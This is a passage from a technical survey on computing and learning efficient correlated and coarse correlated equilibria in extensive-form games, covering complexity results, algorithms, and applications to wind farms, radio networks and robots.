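Liu and colleagues also generated random games and computed the CCE least vulnerable to coalitions. It was nearly as resistant as the best joint distribution without the CCE constraints, and much more resistant than what any of the no-regret rules produced. In random polymatrix games, where they ran 100,000 rounds and allowed coalitions of up to two players, the average play of the no-regret rules became more vulnerable as the games grew. Since the payoffs were random, these results may not hold in games with more structure, such as markets or road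 networks.

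## Games with several moves and hidden information

In all the games so far, each player chooses once and everybody moves at the same time. In poker or an auction with several rounds, players move repeatedly without knowing everything that has happened. A game tree, also called an extensive-form game, describes such a game. At each branching point, either a player chooses the next branch or a random event, such as a card deal or dice roll, determines it with known probabilities. Each path ends at a leaf that lists everybody's payoffs. Branching points that a player cannot tell apart form a single decision point, and the player has to make the same choice at all of them. We assume that players remember everything they have seen and done.

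We can turn a tree into a one-shot game by treating each complete plan as one action. A plan names a move for every decision point that the player might reach. With 30 decision points and two moves at each, a player has over a billion plans, although the tree may have only a few hundred branching points. We could list each player's actions in the succinct games above, but here there are too many to list, so the linear program for one-shot games has too many incentive constraints as well as too many unknowns. *Computing Optimal Ex Ante Correlated Equilibria in Two-Player Sequential Games* (Celli, Coniglio and Gatti, 2019) gives the example of Goofspiel, a card game in which players bid for prizes. With just three cards per player, the program has more than $5\times10^{13}$ unknowns.

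### When the recommendation arrives

In a tree, the mediator can reveal a whole plan at the start or one move at a time. Cheval and colleagues illustrate the difference with a hiring game by Bernhard von Stengel and Françoise Forges. An applicant is strong or weak with equal probability, and only the applicant knows which. The applicant sends an eager or a generic letter, and the company sees the letter and accepts or rejects. The letter itself doesn't affect the payoffs, which are as follows, with the applicant's first:

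| | accept | reject |
|---|---|---|
| **strong** | 4, 10 | 0, 6 |
| **weak** | 6, 0 | 0, 6 |

Welfare is 14 if a strong applicant gets the job and 6 otherwise, so the highest possible average is 10. The mediator can achieve this by secretly picking one of the two letters at random as a password. It tells a strong applicant to send the password, a weak applicant to send a random letter, and the company to accept only the password. A weak applicant gets the job half the time and cannot do better, because each letter is equally likely to be the password. When the company receives the password, the applicant is strong with probability 2/3, so the company gets 20/3 on average by accepting and 6 by rejecting.

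The scheme fails if the applicant receives a complete plan at the start. The plan includes the letter a strong applicant should send, so a weak applicant would see that letter and send it too. Weak applicants would then get the job at least as often as strong ones, and the company would do better to reject everybody. The company therefore always rejects in every correlated equilibrium over complete plans, and welfare is 6.

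There are four main notions of equilibrium with a mediator:

| Notion | What the mediator reveals | When a player may refuse | Best welfare in the hiring game |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal-form CE (NFCE) | the whole plan, at the start | after reading the plan | 6 |
| Extensive-form CE (EFCE) | each move, at its decision point | after hearing the move | 10 |
| Extensive-form CCE (EFCCE) | each move, at its decision point | at each decision point, before hearing the move | 10 |
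| Normal-form CCE (NFCCE) | the whole plan, at the start | only at the start, before reading the plan | 10 |

An NFCCE is a CCE as defined in (1), with plans as actions. In the extensive-form notions, a player who refuses once gets no further recommendations. Farina, Bianchi and Sandholm (2019) introduced EFCCE in *Coarse Correlation in Extensive-Form Games* and proved that every EFCE is an EFCCE and every EFCCE is an NFCCE. Every NFCE is also an EFCE, so the maximum welfare never falls going down the table.

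The two coarse notions allow different divisions of welfare in the hiring game. If strong applicants are always hired, at least one of the letters must get an applicant hired at least half the time. Under EFCCE, a weak applicant could choose that letter instead of following the mediator, so the mediator must get weak applicants hired at least half the time. Under NFCCE, applicants decide whether to follow the mediator before they know if they are strong or weak. An applicant who refuses and always sends the same letter can expect 2.5. An applicant who accepts already expects 2 from the chance of being strong, so the mediator only needs to get weak applicants hired with probability 1/6. The company's highest expected payoff is therefore 7.5 under NFCCE, compared with 6.5 under EFCCE.

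The welfare of the best NFCCE can also exceed that of the best NFCE by any factor. In an example by Celli and colleagues, the mediator chooses with equal probability between two outcomes, worth $k$ and 1 to the first player. The second player gets 0 in both, and has a deviation that gains 1 in the first outcome and loses 1 in the second. If the second player must decide whether to deviate before seeing the plan, the expected gain is 0, so the lottery is an NFCCE with welfare $(k+1)/2$. After seeing the plan, the second player would deviate from the more valuable outcome, and the best NFCE has welfare 1.

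### Chance moves make the problem hard

Von Stengel and Forges proved in 2008 that finding the best NFCE is NP-hard even with two players and no chance moves. They showed that finding the best EFCE takes polynomial time in that setting, but is NP-hard with chance moves or a third player. Celli and colleagues proved that finding the best NFCCE also takes polynomial time for two players without chance moves, and is NP-hard with them. Farina and colleagues proved the same results for EFCCE.

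The hardness proof for two players with chance moves uses a formula like the ones in the satisfiability game. Chance picks a clause, the first player picks a literal in it, and the second player, who learns only which variable the literal contains, chooses "true" or "false". Both players earn 1 if that value makes the literal true and 0 otherwise. If the formula is satisfiable, they can always earn 1 each. If not, every pair of plans fails for at least one clause, so with ten clauses welfare is at most 1.8. The players have identical payoffs, so the best pair of plans is an equilibrium under all four notions. Cheval and colleagues note that later work extended the hardness result for NFCCE to approximation. Unless P = NP, no fast algorithm can always guarantee a certain fixed percentage of the best welfare.

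In games without chance moves, Celli and colleagues can use an oracle for deviation-adjusted welfare. There are too many plans to give each one a dual variable, but we can find a player's best deviation by working backwards through the tree, so one dual variable for each sequence of moves a player can make is enough.

Without chance moves, a pair of plans always leads to the same leaf, and the oracle tries every leaf in turn. The leaf determines both players' payoffs if they obey, and what a player would earn from a given deviation depends only on the other player's plan. The oracle can therefore search for each player's plan separately, looking for the one that allows play to reach the leaf and makes the other player's deviations least attractive. Each search takes one pass through the tree. With chance moves, a pair of plans can lead to several leaves, and the oracle can no longer search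 for the two plans separately.

### Column generation in practice

In practice, Celli and colleagues use column generation, as in the bridge game, adding one pair of plans at a time. They tested two oracles on random two-player games without chance moves, with 20 games of each size and a 12-hour limit. One oracle was the tree search just described, and the other used an integer-programming solver, which can take exponential time in the worst case.

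| Moves in a row | Options per move | Average time, tree search | Average time, integer programming |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 4 | 440 s | 8 s |
| 10 | 2 | 1,122 s | 23 s |
| 12 | 2 | 41,421 s (solved 1 game of 20) | 392 s |
| 13 | 2 | – | 3,368 s |

The tree search is slower despite its polynomial guarantee because it goes through the tree twice for every leaf. The integer-programming oracle also works with chance moves. It solved three-card Goofspiel in 1.7 or 101 seconds, depending on the rule for ties.

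Farina and colleagues then found a much faster method for two-player games without chance moves. Their linear program assigns probabilities only to pairs of move sequences, one per player, that end at decision points on a common path through the game tree. In the largest game they tried, this leaves about one pair in a thousand. On a small version of Battleship, their method found the best NFCCE in 0.36 seconds, while column generation took 25 seconds with integer programming and 30 minutes with a polynomial-time oracle.

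They also compared the three equilibrium notions on a bargaining game in which a smuggler offers a sheriff bribes not to inspect the cargo. In one version, the best welfare was 13.64 for NFCCE, 9.57 for EFCCE and 9.08 for EFCE. In Goofspiel, the best welfare was the same for all three.

### How much the players know privately

In *Optimal Correlated Equilibria in General-Sum Extensive-Form Games*, Zhang, Farina and colleagues (2022) give an algorithm for games with chance moves and any number of players. Its running time is exponential only in $k$, a measure of private information. To compute $k$, we divide the game tree into public states, which are sets of positions such that all players always know which set they are in. For each public state, we count the private situations each player might be in and add these counts across players. The largest total is $k$. If two poker players each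 hold one of six cards and all bets are public, each could be in six private situations, so $k=12$.

The algorithm treats the mediator as a single decision-maker moving from one public state to the next. In each state, the mediator chooses a move for every private situation that could have arisen and tracks who might have refused. The algorithm turns the problem into a network by merging positions that look the same to the mediator, then solves a linear program over the network's edges.

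The size of the network depends on the equilibrium notion. With at most $b$ moves at each point and a tree of depth $d$, the bounds are as follows, up to a factor polynomial in the size of the tree:

| Notion | Bound on the number of edges | Value for $b=2$, $d=10$, $k=12$ |
|---|---|---|
| NFCCE | $(b+1)^k$ | 531,441 |
| EFCCE | $(b+d-2)^k$ | $10^{12}$ |
| EFCE | $(bd)^k$ | about $4\times10^{15}$ |

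Under NFCCE, players can refuse only at the start. Under EFCCE and EFCE, they can refuse at any decision point, so the mediator has more possibilities to track. Zhang and colleagues prove that some such gap between NFCCE and the other two is unavoidable if the standard conjecture FPT ≠ W[1] holds. No algorithm can then optimise over the mediator's possible schemes for EFCCE or EFCE in time $f(k)$ times a polynomial, for any function $f$. This does not rule out finding the best equilibrium without solving that more general problem, but nobody knows how to do so.

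Actual networks can be much smaller than the bounds. In a version of Battleship with $k=12$ and 191,916 leaves, the EFCE network had 7.2 million edges, and the algorithm found the best EFCE in under two minutes. Earlier methods ran out of memory or failed to finish in six hours. Finding the best NFCCE took three seconds.

For two-player games with a larger $k$, the same researchers developed an improved form of column generation. They tested it on a ride-sharing game in which a company recommends routes to two competing drivers but cannot enforce its recommendations. With $k=44$, the network no longer fitted into 64 gigabytes of memory. Column generation found the best NFCCE, with a welfare of 10.96, in three seconds and the best EFCE, with a welfare of 10.79, in under seven minutes.

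### A mediator against a deviator

Zhang, Farina and colleagues (2023), in *Computing Optimal Equilibria and Mechanisms via Learning in Zero-Sum Extensive-Form Games*, find the best equilibrium by having two programs play against each other. A "mediator" chooses a joint distribution $x$ over plans, and a "deviator" chooses a deviation $d_p$ for every player $p$. If $g_p(x,d_p)$ is what player $p$ would gain from that deviation, the mediator receives

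$$w(x)-\lambda\sum_p g_p(x,d_p)$$

and the deviator receives the negative of this. If $\lambda$ is large enough, tempting a player to deviate costs the mediator more than it could gain in welfare, so its best strategy is the best equilibrium. The deviator's probabilities, multiplied by $\lambda$, act as the prices in the dual (5).

If both programs use standard no-regret rules, the mediator's average strategy approaches the set of best equilibria at a rate of $T^{-1/4}$ over $T$ rounds. Optimistic rules improve this to $T^{-1/2}$. In another version, the mediator's latest strategy converges at a rate of $T^{-1/4}$, so averaging is unnecessary.

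A large $\lambda$ makes payoffs vary widely, which hinders learning with neural networks. For that case, Zhang and colleagues fix a welfare target and let the deviator exploit either a shortfall from the target or a player's gain from disobeying. A binary search then finds the highest achievable target, as in the approximate algorithm for one-shot games.

They compared the version with a fixed $\lambda$ to linear programming on 23 benchmark games, with a tolerance of 1 per cent of the payoff range and a limit of one hour:

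| Notion | Games solved by linear programming | Games solved by learning |
|---|---|---|
| NFCCE | 19 | 22 |
| EFCCE | 14 | 20 |
| EFCE | 14 | 18 |

On the larger games, learning was often more than ten times as fast, though the comparison favours it somewhat because the times are for the best of several settings tried on each game. The problem is still NP-hard, and each round of the method can take time exponential in $k$. Although the method uses learning rules, it is a centralised algorithm, in which one computer plays both sides and needs the whole game tree.

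Under all the notions above, the mediator's advice to one player may not depend on what another player has seen during the game. Zhang and colleagues trace the hardness to this restriction. If players can report what they know and the mediator can use these reports to advise the others, finding the best equilibrium takes polynomial time.

### Where correlated equilibria are harder than Nash equilibria

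When a table lists every payoff, the best CE is easy to find and the best Nash equilibrium is hard. Cheval and colleagues proved in 2025 that the order reverses in game trees if players receive complete plans. Their problem is to decide whether some equilibrium reaches a given welfare, in trees with chance moves and any number of players. For Nash equilibrium, this problem is complete for ∃R, the class of questions that reduce to whether a system of polynomial equations and inequalities has a solution in real numbers. For NFCE, it is PSPACE-hard, or at least as hard as every question a computer can answer with a polynomial amount of memory. PSPACE contains ∃R, so the problem is strictly harder for NFCE unless the two classes are equal.

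The proof uses trees in which the best NFCE has to randomise over exponentially many plans. One player assigns "true" or "false" to a list of variables, and each variable also has a guesser. Depending on a chance move, a guesser either has to name the value of an earlier variable or may bet at even odds on its own variable. Welfare is highest only if guessers name earlier values correctly and always decline the bet. A guesser's plan therefore reveals all the earlier values, and the guesser declines only if its own variable is still equally likely to be true or false. This applies to every variable, so all $2^n$ assignments of $n$ variables must be equally likely. The full proof adds variables without a bet, so that the mediator can choose their values.

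The argument depends on guessers reading their whole plan before they decide whether to bet. Under EFCE they hear only the move for the decision point they have reached, and under the coarse notions they decide whether to bet before hearing that move. Cheval and colleagues show that in these cases the payoffs and incentives depend on only polynomially many probabilities. A counting argument similar to the one for one-shot games then shows that some best equilibrium uses polynomially many combinations of plans. Cheval and colleagues use a list of these combinations as a short proof that the welfare is achievable, which puts the problem in NP. The reversal therefore does not apply to coarse correlated equilibria.

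The complexity of deciding whether an equilibrium reaches a given welfare is now as follows:

| Notion | Two players, no chance moves | Two players, chance moves | Any number of players, chance moves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nash | NP-complete | NP-complete | ∃R-complete |
| NFCE | NP-hard | NP-hard | PSPACE-hard |
| EFCE, EFCCE, NFCCE | polynomial time | NP-complete | NP-complete |
| Agent-form CE and CCE | NP-complete | NP-complete | NP-complete |

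In the agent-form notions, a player may deviate at only one decision point and must follow the recommendations everywhere else. A welfare-maximising EFCE, EFCCE or NFCCE can still be found in polynomial time in two-player games with chance moves if both players see the outcome of each chance move.

The exact complexity for NFCE remains open. The best known algorithm writes out the whole payoff table, which takes exponential time. Cheval and colleagues claimed that PSPACE-hardness also holds without chance moves, but withdrew the claim after finding a gap in the proof.

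## What centralised algorithms must know, and why engineering systems often cannot supply it

All the algorithms above start from a complete description of the game. Borowski and colleagues point out that many engineering systems made of separate agents have no such description, so the usefulness of these algorithms there "may be limited". They make this point in passing and do not test it. They also do not claim that centralised algorithms always fail, and engineers do have good models of some systems.

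To run such a system at its efficient CCE, a central computer needs every agent's payoff function, and the game must belong to a class the computer can solve. The computer's recommendations must then reach the agents in time, the agents must follow them, and the game must not change too much in the meantime.

### Collecting the payoffs

Ten robots with five actions each have $5^{10}=9{,}765{,}625$ action profiles. Each profile has ten payoffs, so the full table holds 97,656,250 numbers. At eight bytes each they take up about 780 megabytes, which fits on a phone. The hard part is finding out what the numbers are, and how long this takes depends on how long it takes to observe one profile:

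| Source of the payoffs | Time per profile | Time for the whole table |
|---|---|---|
| Fast simulation | 1 millisecond | 2.7 hours |
| Trial with real robots | 1 minute | 19 years |
| Field test lasting 100 hours | 100 hours | 111,000 years |

Known structure can greatly reduce the number of trials needed. Suppose the robots stand in a line and each one's payoff depends only on its own action and those of its immediate neighbours. Then 1,050 numbers describe the game, and 125 trials are enough to measure them all, because robots three places apart can take the same action in every trial. At a minute each, the trials take about two hours. But someone has to know beforehand that more distant robots don't affect a robot's payoff.

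The problem is less serious if the information exists but is scattered among the agents. *Computational foundations of the human world* (Hamilton, Yadav and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes where information resides from where computation takes place. In elections and auctions, for example, a central body collects what individuals know and then computes the result. Robots that know their own payoff functions could report them in the same way, but robots with different owners may have reasons to misreport. In chicken, if the row driver reported double its true payoffs, the efficient CCE under the reported payoffs would be the one where it always goes, and its true payoff would rise from 10/3 to 5.

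In a wind farm, nobody knows the payoff functions. Each turbine leaves a wake of slow, turbulent air that reduces the output of the turbines behind it. An upwind turbine can turn slightly away from the wind so that its wake misses the others (wake steering). *Achieving Pareto Optimality Through Distributed Learning* (Marden, Young and Pao, 2011) uses wind farms as its main example of a system that lacks the necessary information. It reports that turbines could not observe each other's actions because they had no suitable communication system, and that engineers did not understand the airflow well enough to say how the turbines' joint actions determine total output.

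Engineers can now model these wakes, but still inaccurately. Siguenza-Alvarado, Harrison and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing engineering wake models against operational data*, compared four combinations of wake models with measurements from Lillgrund, a Swedish offshore farm with 48 turbines. The errors in total output ranged from −13 to +30 per cent. For individual turbines, the average error was between 3 and 23 per cent. They warn that a prediction for the whole farm can look accurate because errors at individual turbines cancel out. An accurate total is not enough for computing equilibria, because each incentive constraint in (1) involves one agent's payoffs.

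A controller only has to compare options, so an inaccurate model can still be useful. A model that overstates a turbine's output by 20 per cent at every angle still identifies the best angle, but errors that differ between options can lead the controller to choose the wrong one.

### Asking for payoffs one at a time

Instead of collecting the whole table, the computer could ask for payoffs as it needs them. Hart and Nisan (2013), in *The Query Complexity of Correlated Equilibria*, study algorithms that may ask for the payoffs at any profile. For finding some approximate equilibrium, this works well. A randomised method based on regret needs at most

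$$\frac{32\,nm\ln(2nm)}{\varepsilon^2}$$

payoffs on average. For the ten robots and $\varepsilon=0.1$, this is about 740,000, or less than 1 per cent of the table.

Both randomisation and approximation are necessary. Hart and Nisan prove that a deterministic algorithm needs exponentially many queries in the worst case, even to find a very rough approximation. For an exact equilibrium, the number of queries plus the number of profiles in the answer is exponential even with randomisation. Their proofs use games with two actions per player, where CE and CCE coincide, so the results hold for CCE too.

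Choosing the best equilibrium is harder still. Suppose all ten robots earn 1 at one secret profile and nothing at any other. The secret profile is an equilibrium with welfare 10. Because all the other profiles give the same payoffs, a computer can only find it by trying profiles one by one, which takes about 4.9 million tries on average. Randomising does not help, and neither does accepting an approximate equilibrium or one with only half the best welfare. Hart and Nisan use a similar hidden entry to show that solving linear programs in general can take about as many queries as there are unknowns.

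Even when the computer can quickly answer its own queries, as in a succinct game, finding the best CCE is NP-hard in general, because each answer describes only one profile.

The ellipsoid algorithm for finding some CCE needs a different kind of query, one that returns an expected payoff under independent play. Hart and Nisan point out that computing one such payoff exactly can require a query for every profile, which is 9,765,625 queries for the robots. Sampling gives an estimate much faster, but then the algorithm is no longer exact.

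### Does the game have a convenient structure?

Some engineering problems fit a tractable class well. In *Reaching Correlated Equilibria Through Multi-agent Learning*, Cigler and Faltings (2011) analyse $N$ wireless devices that share $C$ channels, where $N \geq C$. In each time slot, a device gets 1 if it has a channel to itself, a negative payoff if it collides, and 0 if it stays silent. The game is symmetric, and its efficient CCE can be found without an algorithm: the mediator picks $C$ devices at random and gives each its own channel. Welfare is then $C$, the highest possible, and no device would gain by always transmitting on one channel instead, because it would mostly collide.

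The structure is less convenient if the devices are spread out and only nearby ones interfere, because it then matters which devices share a channel as well as how many do. This is a graphical game, and its treewidth can be large. For a hundred devices on a ten-by-ten grid, with interference only between neighbours, the treewidth is ten.

In a wind farm, several wakes can combine before they reach a turbine. At Lillgrund, the wake models' errors grew with distance into the farm, and the models that accumulated the effects of successive wakes agreed better with the measurements. This suggests that a turbine's output depends on more than its nearest upwind neighbour. The graph of which turbines affect which also changes with the wind direction.

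None of this proves that a particular wind farm or radio network is hard to optimise, and a solver may handle a moderate-sized system even if it has no special structure. For ten robots, the full linear program has almost ten million unknowns but only 50 incentive constraints.

### Delivering the recommendations

In the channel game, the payoffs are simple and the best equilibrium is obvious, but there may be nobody to implement it. Cigler and Faltings consider devices that belong to different organisations. A coordinator would have to exchange messages with them before they transmit. The devices have no count of how many others there are, and can detect only whether their own transmission succeeded or whether a channel they were monitoring was free.

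Instructions can also arrive late where agents are often out of contact. In data ferrying, an unmanned aircraft carries data between ground stations, and new instructions may have to wait until it comes within range. Planners can avoid this delay by fixing the route in advance. *Cascaded Optimization of Aircraft Trajectories for Persistent Data Ferrying* (Carfang, Frew and Kingston, 2014) addresses this kind of planning, and *Cascaded Optimization for a Persistent Data Ferrying Unmanned Aircraft* (2015) gives a fast method for designing a repeating route and a schedule of radio links for one aircraft. With a single aircraft and stationary ground stations, central planning is natural and there is no game to solve.

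The same idea works for a CCE. At least one welfare-maximising CCE uses at most $nm+1$ profiles, which is 51 for the ten robots. Before the robots set off, the computer can give each one a list with a row for each profile, showing that robot's action and the profile's probability. In each round, the robots then only need to observe the same random number to pick the same row. Cigler and Faltings suggest that background noise on some radio frequency could provide this number.

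A robot that sees the random number before it decides whether to comply can exploit it, just as the row player could after hearing B in the three-by-three game. This way of delivering a CCE is therefore safe only if the agents commit in advance, for example because their software simply executes the list.

Agents could also follow a fixed cycle, which needs no random signal. Borowski and colleagues accept that predictable cycles may suit data ferrying, but warn that others could exploit them in many situations, such as a contest between two teams. Even if a team's cycle produces the right average behaviour, its opponents can work out its next move.

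Some wind farms can now communicate with a central controller. *Validating wake steering with open data* (Clerc, Torner and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial of one at Hill of Towie, a 21-turbine farm. The developer RES, which sells the controller, added only one computer to the site, and that computer sends commands through the turbines' existing control protocol.

### Will the agents comply?

The turbines at Hill of Towie have to comply. For agents with separate owners, the equilibrium conditions are supposed to make compliance worthwhile, but at the efficient CCE they often only just do. In chicken, a row driver who refuses the best lottery and always goes still gets 10/3, but the column driver's payoff falls from 10/3 to 2/3. A small error in the estimated payoffs could therefore make it profitable for one driver to refuse, at a large loss to the other.

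The computer can add a safety margin by requiring that every agent lose at least a fixed amount by refusing. In chicken, a margin of 0.1 lowers the best welfare from 6.67 to 6.53. The margin makes compliance robust to small errors in the payoffs, but it doesn't protect the other agents when one breaks down or loses contact, because the equilibrium conditions don't limit how much one agent's deviation reduces the others' payoffs.

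Unless a contract or locked software binds their agents, owners may refuse even a lottery that benefits them, as subjects did in a laboratory experiment by Georgalos and colleagues.

### When the game changes

A wind farm's payoffs change with the weather. As *SCaLE* (2026) explains, the wind direction drifts, and the effect of one turbine on another depends on turbulence and other atmospheric conditions that a controller cannot observe.

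The usual remedy is to solve the problem in advance for many conditions and store the results in a lookup table. *Offline Reinforcement Learning for Wind Farm Control* (Su, Dong and colleagues, 2026) describes one weakness of such tables, which is that interpolating between stored wind directions can give poor settings. If an upwind turbine should turn left for one direction and right for the next, interpolation may leave it facing straight into the wind, so its wake hits the turbines behind.

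The other weakness is that turbines break down or go offline for maintenance, and each outage changes the pattern of wakes. A farm with 21 turbines has about two million combinations of working and idle turbines. Su and colleagues conclude that tables for all realistic combinations quickly become impractical in a large farm. The number of tables may be manageable for a farm of 21, since only 232 combinations have at most two turbines out.

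Radio networks change too, as users come and go. From 2016 to 2019, the US defence research agency DARPA ran a contest in which rival teams' autonomous radios had to share frequencies without a fixed plan. The final included scenarios with shrinking bandwidth and sudden surges in demand. DARPA (2019) concluded that such radios can outperform static allocation by humans. Critical Comms' *Spectrum challenge in the 'colosseum'* reports that in a preliminary round, six teams' radios each carried more applications than under a handcrafted plan, while four other networks in the area also improved.

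These results show that a fixed plan works poorly when the game changes. The comparison did not include a central computer that keeps updating its plan, so the results don't show that decentralised control would beat one.

Change also causes problems for methods that need no model. Su and colleagues point out that model-free searches which test settings directly on the farm must average out turbulence over long periods and start converging again whenever the wind changes. Borowski and colleagues' learning rule also assumes that the same game repeats. A central computer with a good model may therefore adapt faster than agents that learn by trial and error.

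### "The engineer designs the payoffs"

Engineers can choose the formula for their agents' payoffs without knowing the payoff at every action profile. Su and colleagues, for example, reward their controller for total power minus a small penalty for turning turbines away from the wind. They chose this formula, but they treat the relationship between turbine angles and power as unknown, so the controller has to learn from measurements.

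Engineers are also limited in which payoffs they can assign. A common choice is an agent's marginal contribution, which is total output minus what the output would be if that agent were inactive. This always produces a potential game, and the profile with the highest total output also maximises the potential. But Marden and colleagues point out that calculating a turbine's marginal contribution requires an estimate of what the farm would produce without that turbine, which may be impossible to get without a good model of the airflow.

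Measuring such differences directly is slow. At Hill of Towie, Clerc and colleagues switched the controller on and off every 50 minutes from January to April 2026 to compare a single control strategy with normal operation. They estimate that it raises annual energy output by 0.7 per cent, with an uncertainty of 0.4 per cent, so the true gain could be close to zero. Only three pairs of turbines had more than 100 hours of data, the minimum for inclusion in the wake-steering estimate.

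The objection is right when a computer calculates the payoffs from data it already has, and the remaining difficulty is then computational. For example, if software agents divide up computing jobs with known running times, the engineer can evaluate any profile without trying it out.

### "A team should simply maximise welfare"

If one owner controls all the agents, the incentive constraints seem pointless, because no agent will refuse its instructions and the constraints can only lower the best achievable welfare. Marden and colleagues take this view and design a learning rule for finding the profile with the highest welfare, whether or not it is an equilibrium.

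Equilibrium need not conflict with this goal. *Wind farm power output optimization using cooperative control methods* (Deljouyi, 2020) models a wind farm as a game in which all turbines have the same payoff. If this payoff is total output, no turbine can gain by deviating from the profile with the highest output, so that profile is an efficient CCE. Selecting the best equilibrium is then the same as maximising welfare, which can still be hard.

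It makes a big difference if each turbine instead cares about its own output. Clerc and colleagues measured these changes when the upwind turbine in each pair steered its wake:

| Pair (upwind, downwind) | Upwind turbine's output | Downwind turbine's output | Pair's total output |
|---|---|---|---|
| T11, T14 | −0.4% | +2.6% | +1.0% |
| T03, T07 | 0.0% | +4.5% | +2.1% |
| T02, T05 | −0.2% | +1.9% | +0.8% |

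The differences are small and uncertain, particularly for the last pair, but the downwind turbine gets nearly all the benefit. If every turbine had a separate owner, and facing the wind always maximised a turbine's own output, then facing the wind would be a strictly dominant action and the only CCE would be for all turbines to do so. Even a perfect algorithm for finding the efficient CCE would leave the farm as it was. To benefit from wake steering, the owners would have to share revenue or compensate each other, which would change the payoffs.

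So the objection is right for a farm with one owner, but not for devices that belong to different organisations, such as the radios in the channel game. It is also incomplete for a team with an opponent. Borowski and colleagues explain that a team in a zero-sum contest may need to randomise over joint actions, because an opponent can exploit any single joint action.

### "Learn a model first, then compute"

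The strongest case for centralised algorithms is that engineers who lack a description of the game can collect data, fit a model, and solve the game that the model describes.

How well this works depends on the size of the errors. Suppose the model's estimate of every agent's payoff is within $\eta$ of the truth at every profile. The gain from a deviation is the difference between two payoffs, so the model can misjudge it by at most $2\eta$. The true efficient CCE is therefore at least a $2\eta$-CCE in the model. If the computer finds the best $2\eta$-CCE of the model, then in the real game:

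- no agent can gain more than $4\eta$ by deviating;
- welfare is at most $2n\eta$ below that of the true efficient CCE.

For ten robots and $\eta=0.01$, the gains are at most 0.04 and the loss of welfare is at most 0.2. If the errors were as large as the average errors for individual turbines at Lillgrund, 3 to 23 per cent of the payoff range, the bound on the gains would be 12 to 92 per cent of that range, and a bound of 92 per cent guarantees almost nothing. The true gains may be much smaller, because an error that affects all of an agent's options equally cancels out.

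The data must also cover the right situations. Su and colleagues note that a controller can learn about wake steering from records of normal operation only if the turbines' angles varied enough. To find an equilibrium, the computer also needs to know what each agent would earn from deviations that the agent may never have tried. The secret-profile example shows that some assumption about the game's structure is necessary, because without one, no amount of data about other profiles would reveal the best one. For wind farms, the physics of wakes provides such an assumption. However, an abstract in WindEurope's *Presentations* (2026) warns that different wake models, or different parameters in the same model, can give materially different estimates of the gain, and proposes using a farm's own operating data to choose and tune the model.

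Central computation is hard to beat when it has a well-calibrated model. Su and colleagues tested several controllers in a wind tunnel with three small turbines, using five days of recorded wind directions compressed into 90 minutes. A lookup table from a model calibrated on data performed about as well as their method, which learns from past records without a wake model. Their method produced about 10 per cent more power than turbines that faced the wind. However, the records it learned from included runs of the model-based tables, so the experiment does not show that a farm could have reached the same result without a model. Wind speed and turbulence were also constant, which made the wakes easier to model than they would be outdoors.

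Alternatively, the turbines can search for good settings themselves. *A Model-Free Approach to Wind Farm Control Using Game Theoretic Methods* (Marden, Ruben and Pao, 2013) applies a fully decentralised learning rule that provably maximises energy production without a model of the airflow. *Selecting efficient correlated equilibria through distributed learning* (Marden, 2017) gives a rule for efficient CCEs in which each player needs to know only its own payoffs.

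## Why ordinary no-regret learning does not select the best equilibrium

Agents without a model of their game can still learn while they play it. If they all use no-regret rules, their average play approaches the set of CCEs, but the no-regret property does not determine which CCE it approaches.

### Approaching the set faster

Much recent research is about how quickly learners approach the set of CCEs. In *Faster Rates for No-Regret Learning in General Games via Cautious Optimism* (2025), each agent lowers its learning rate when its regret becomes very negative, meaning it is doing far better than any fixed action would have done. *Cautious Optimism* (2025) extends this idea to a general method with near-constant total regret. The exploitability of average play then falls roughly like $1/T$ over $T$ rounds, compared with $1/\sqrt T$ for classical rules. Both guarantees hold for whichever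 CCE the agents approach.

*V-Learning* (Jin, Liu and colleagues, 2021) proves a similar result for Markov games, where the agents' actions also affect which game they play next. The amount of play the agents need to find an approximate CCE depends on the largest number of actions any one agent has, not on the number of action profiles. For ten agents with ten actions each, the relevant number is 10 instead of $10^{10}$. This works because the agents only need to find some CCE. Finding the best one can require trying profiles one by one, as in the earlier example with a secret profile.

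### One learning rule, different outcomes

Multiplicative weights is a standard no-regret rule. After each round, a player multiplies the weight on each action by $e^{\eta u}$, where $u$ is what the action would have earned and $\eta$ is the learning rate. The player then chooses actions with probability proportional to their weights.

Suppose two players use this rule in the stag hunt from the experiments by Liu and colleagues, and each responds to the other's current mixed strategy. If the other player hunts a stag with probability $q$, hunting a stag earns $0.6q-0.4$ more than hunting hares. A player therefore moves towards the stag only if $q$ is above 2/3. We can work out where play ends up from different starting points:

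| Initial probability of "stag" (first, second player) | Learning rates | Outcome | Welfare |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5, 0.5 | 0.1, 0.1 | both hunt hares | 1 |
| 0.7, 0.7 | 0.1, 0.1 | both hunt a stag | 2 |
| 0.9, 0.5 | 0.1, 0.1 | both hunt a stag | 2 |
| 0.9, 0.5 | 0.5, 0.1 | both hunt hares | 1 |

In the last two rows, the first player initially moves towards hares and the second towards the stag. For small learning rates, both players end up hunting hares if the first learns more than about 3.6 times as fast as the second. Average regret tends to zero in all four cases.

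In other games, multiplicative weights misses the efficient CCE from every starting point. In the three-by-three game at the start, the efficient CCE mixes (T,R) and (B,L) and has welfare 1.6. Row B earns 0.25 less than row M against L and the same against the other columns, so the weight on B shrinks relative to M whenever the column player might play L. Either the column player keeps playing L and the row player eventually stops playing B, or L becomes rare. In both cases, (B,L) disappears from average play. The same argument applies to (T,R), because column R earns less than column M against T and never earns more. All other profiles have welfare of at most 1, so average welfare ends up no higher than 1.

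### Rounds of play as a mixture

Beyond these examples, *Barriers to Welfare Maximization with No-Regret Learning*, by Anagnostides and colleagues, shows that no learning rule that uses a reasonable amount of computation can always reach the best equilibrium within a limited number of rounds. This holds even if the players know the whole game and coordinate beforehand.

The argument uses the form of average play. In each round, the players choose independently, so their joint distribution is a product of two mixed strategies. After $T$ rounds, average play is a mixture of $T$ such products. A CCE of this form is called $T$-sparse. A 1-sparse CCE is a Nash equilibrium.

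In the game of chicken, the best Nash equilibrium has welfare 6, but two rounds of play are enough to produce the efficient CCE, which has welfare 20/3. In one round, the row driver always stops and the column driver goes with probability 2/3. In the other, they swap roles. Averaged over the two rounds, each of the three profiles in which at least one driver stops has probability 1/3.

An equilibrium's sparsity can be smaller than the number of profiles it puts probability on. A mixture of $T$ profiles is always $T$-sparse, but a single product of mixed strategies, which is 1-sparse, can put probability on every profile in the game.

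For two-player games with $m$ actions each, the theorem is as follows. For any $\delta>0$ there is a constant $c$ such that it is NP-hard to find an $m^{1-\delta}$-sparse CCE with

- exploitability of at most $m^{-c}$, and
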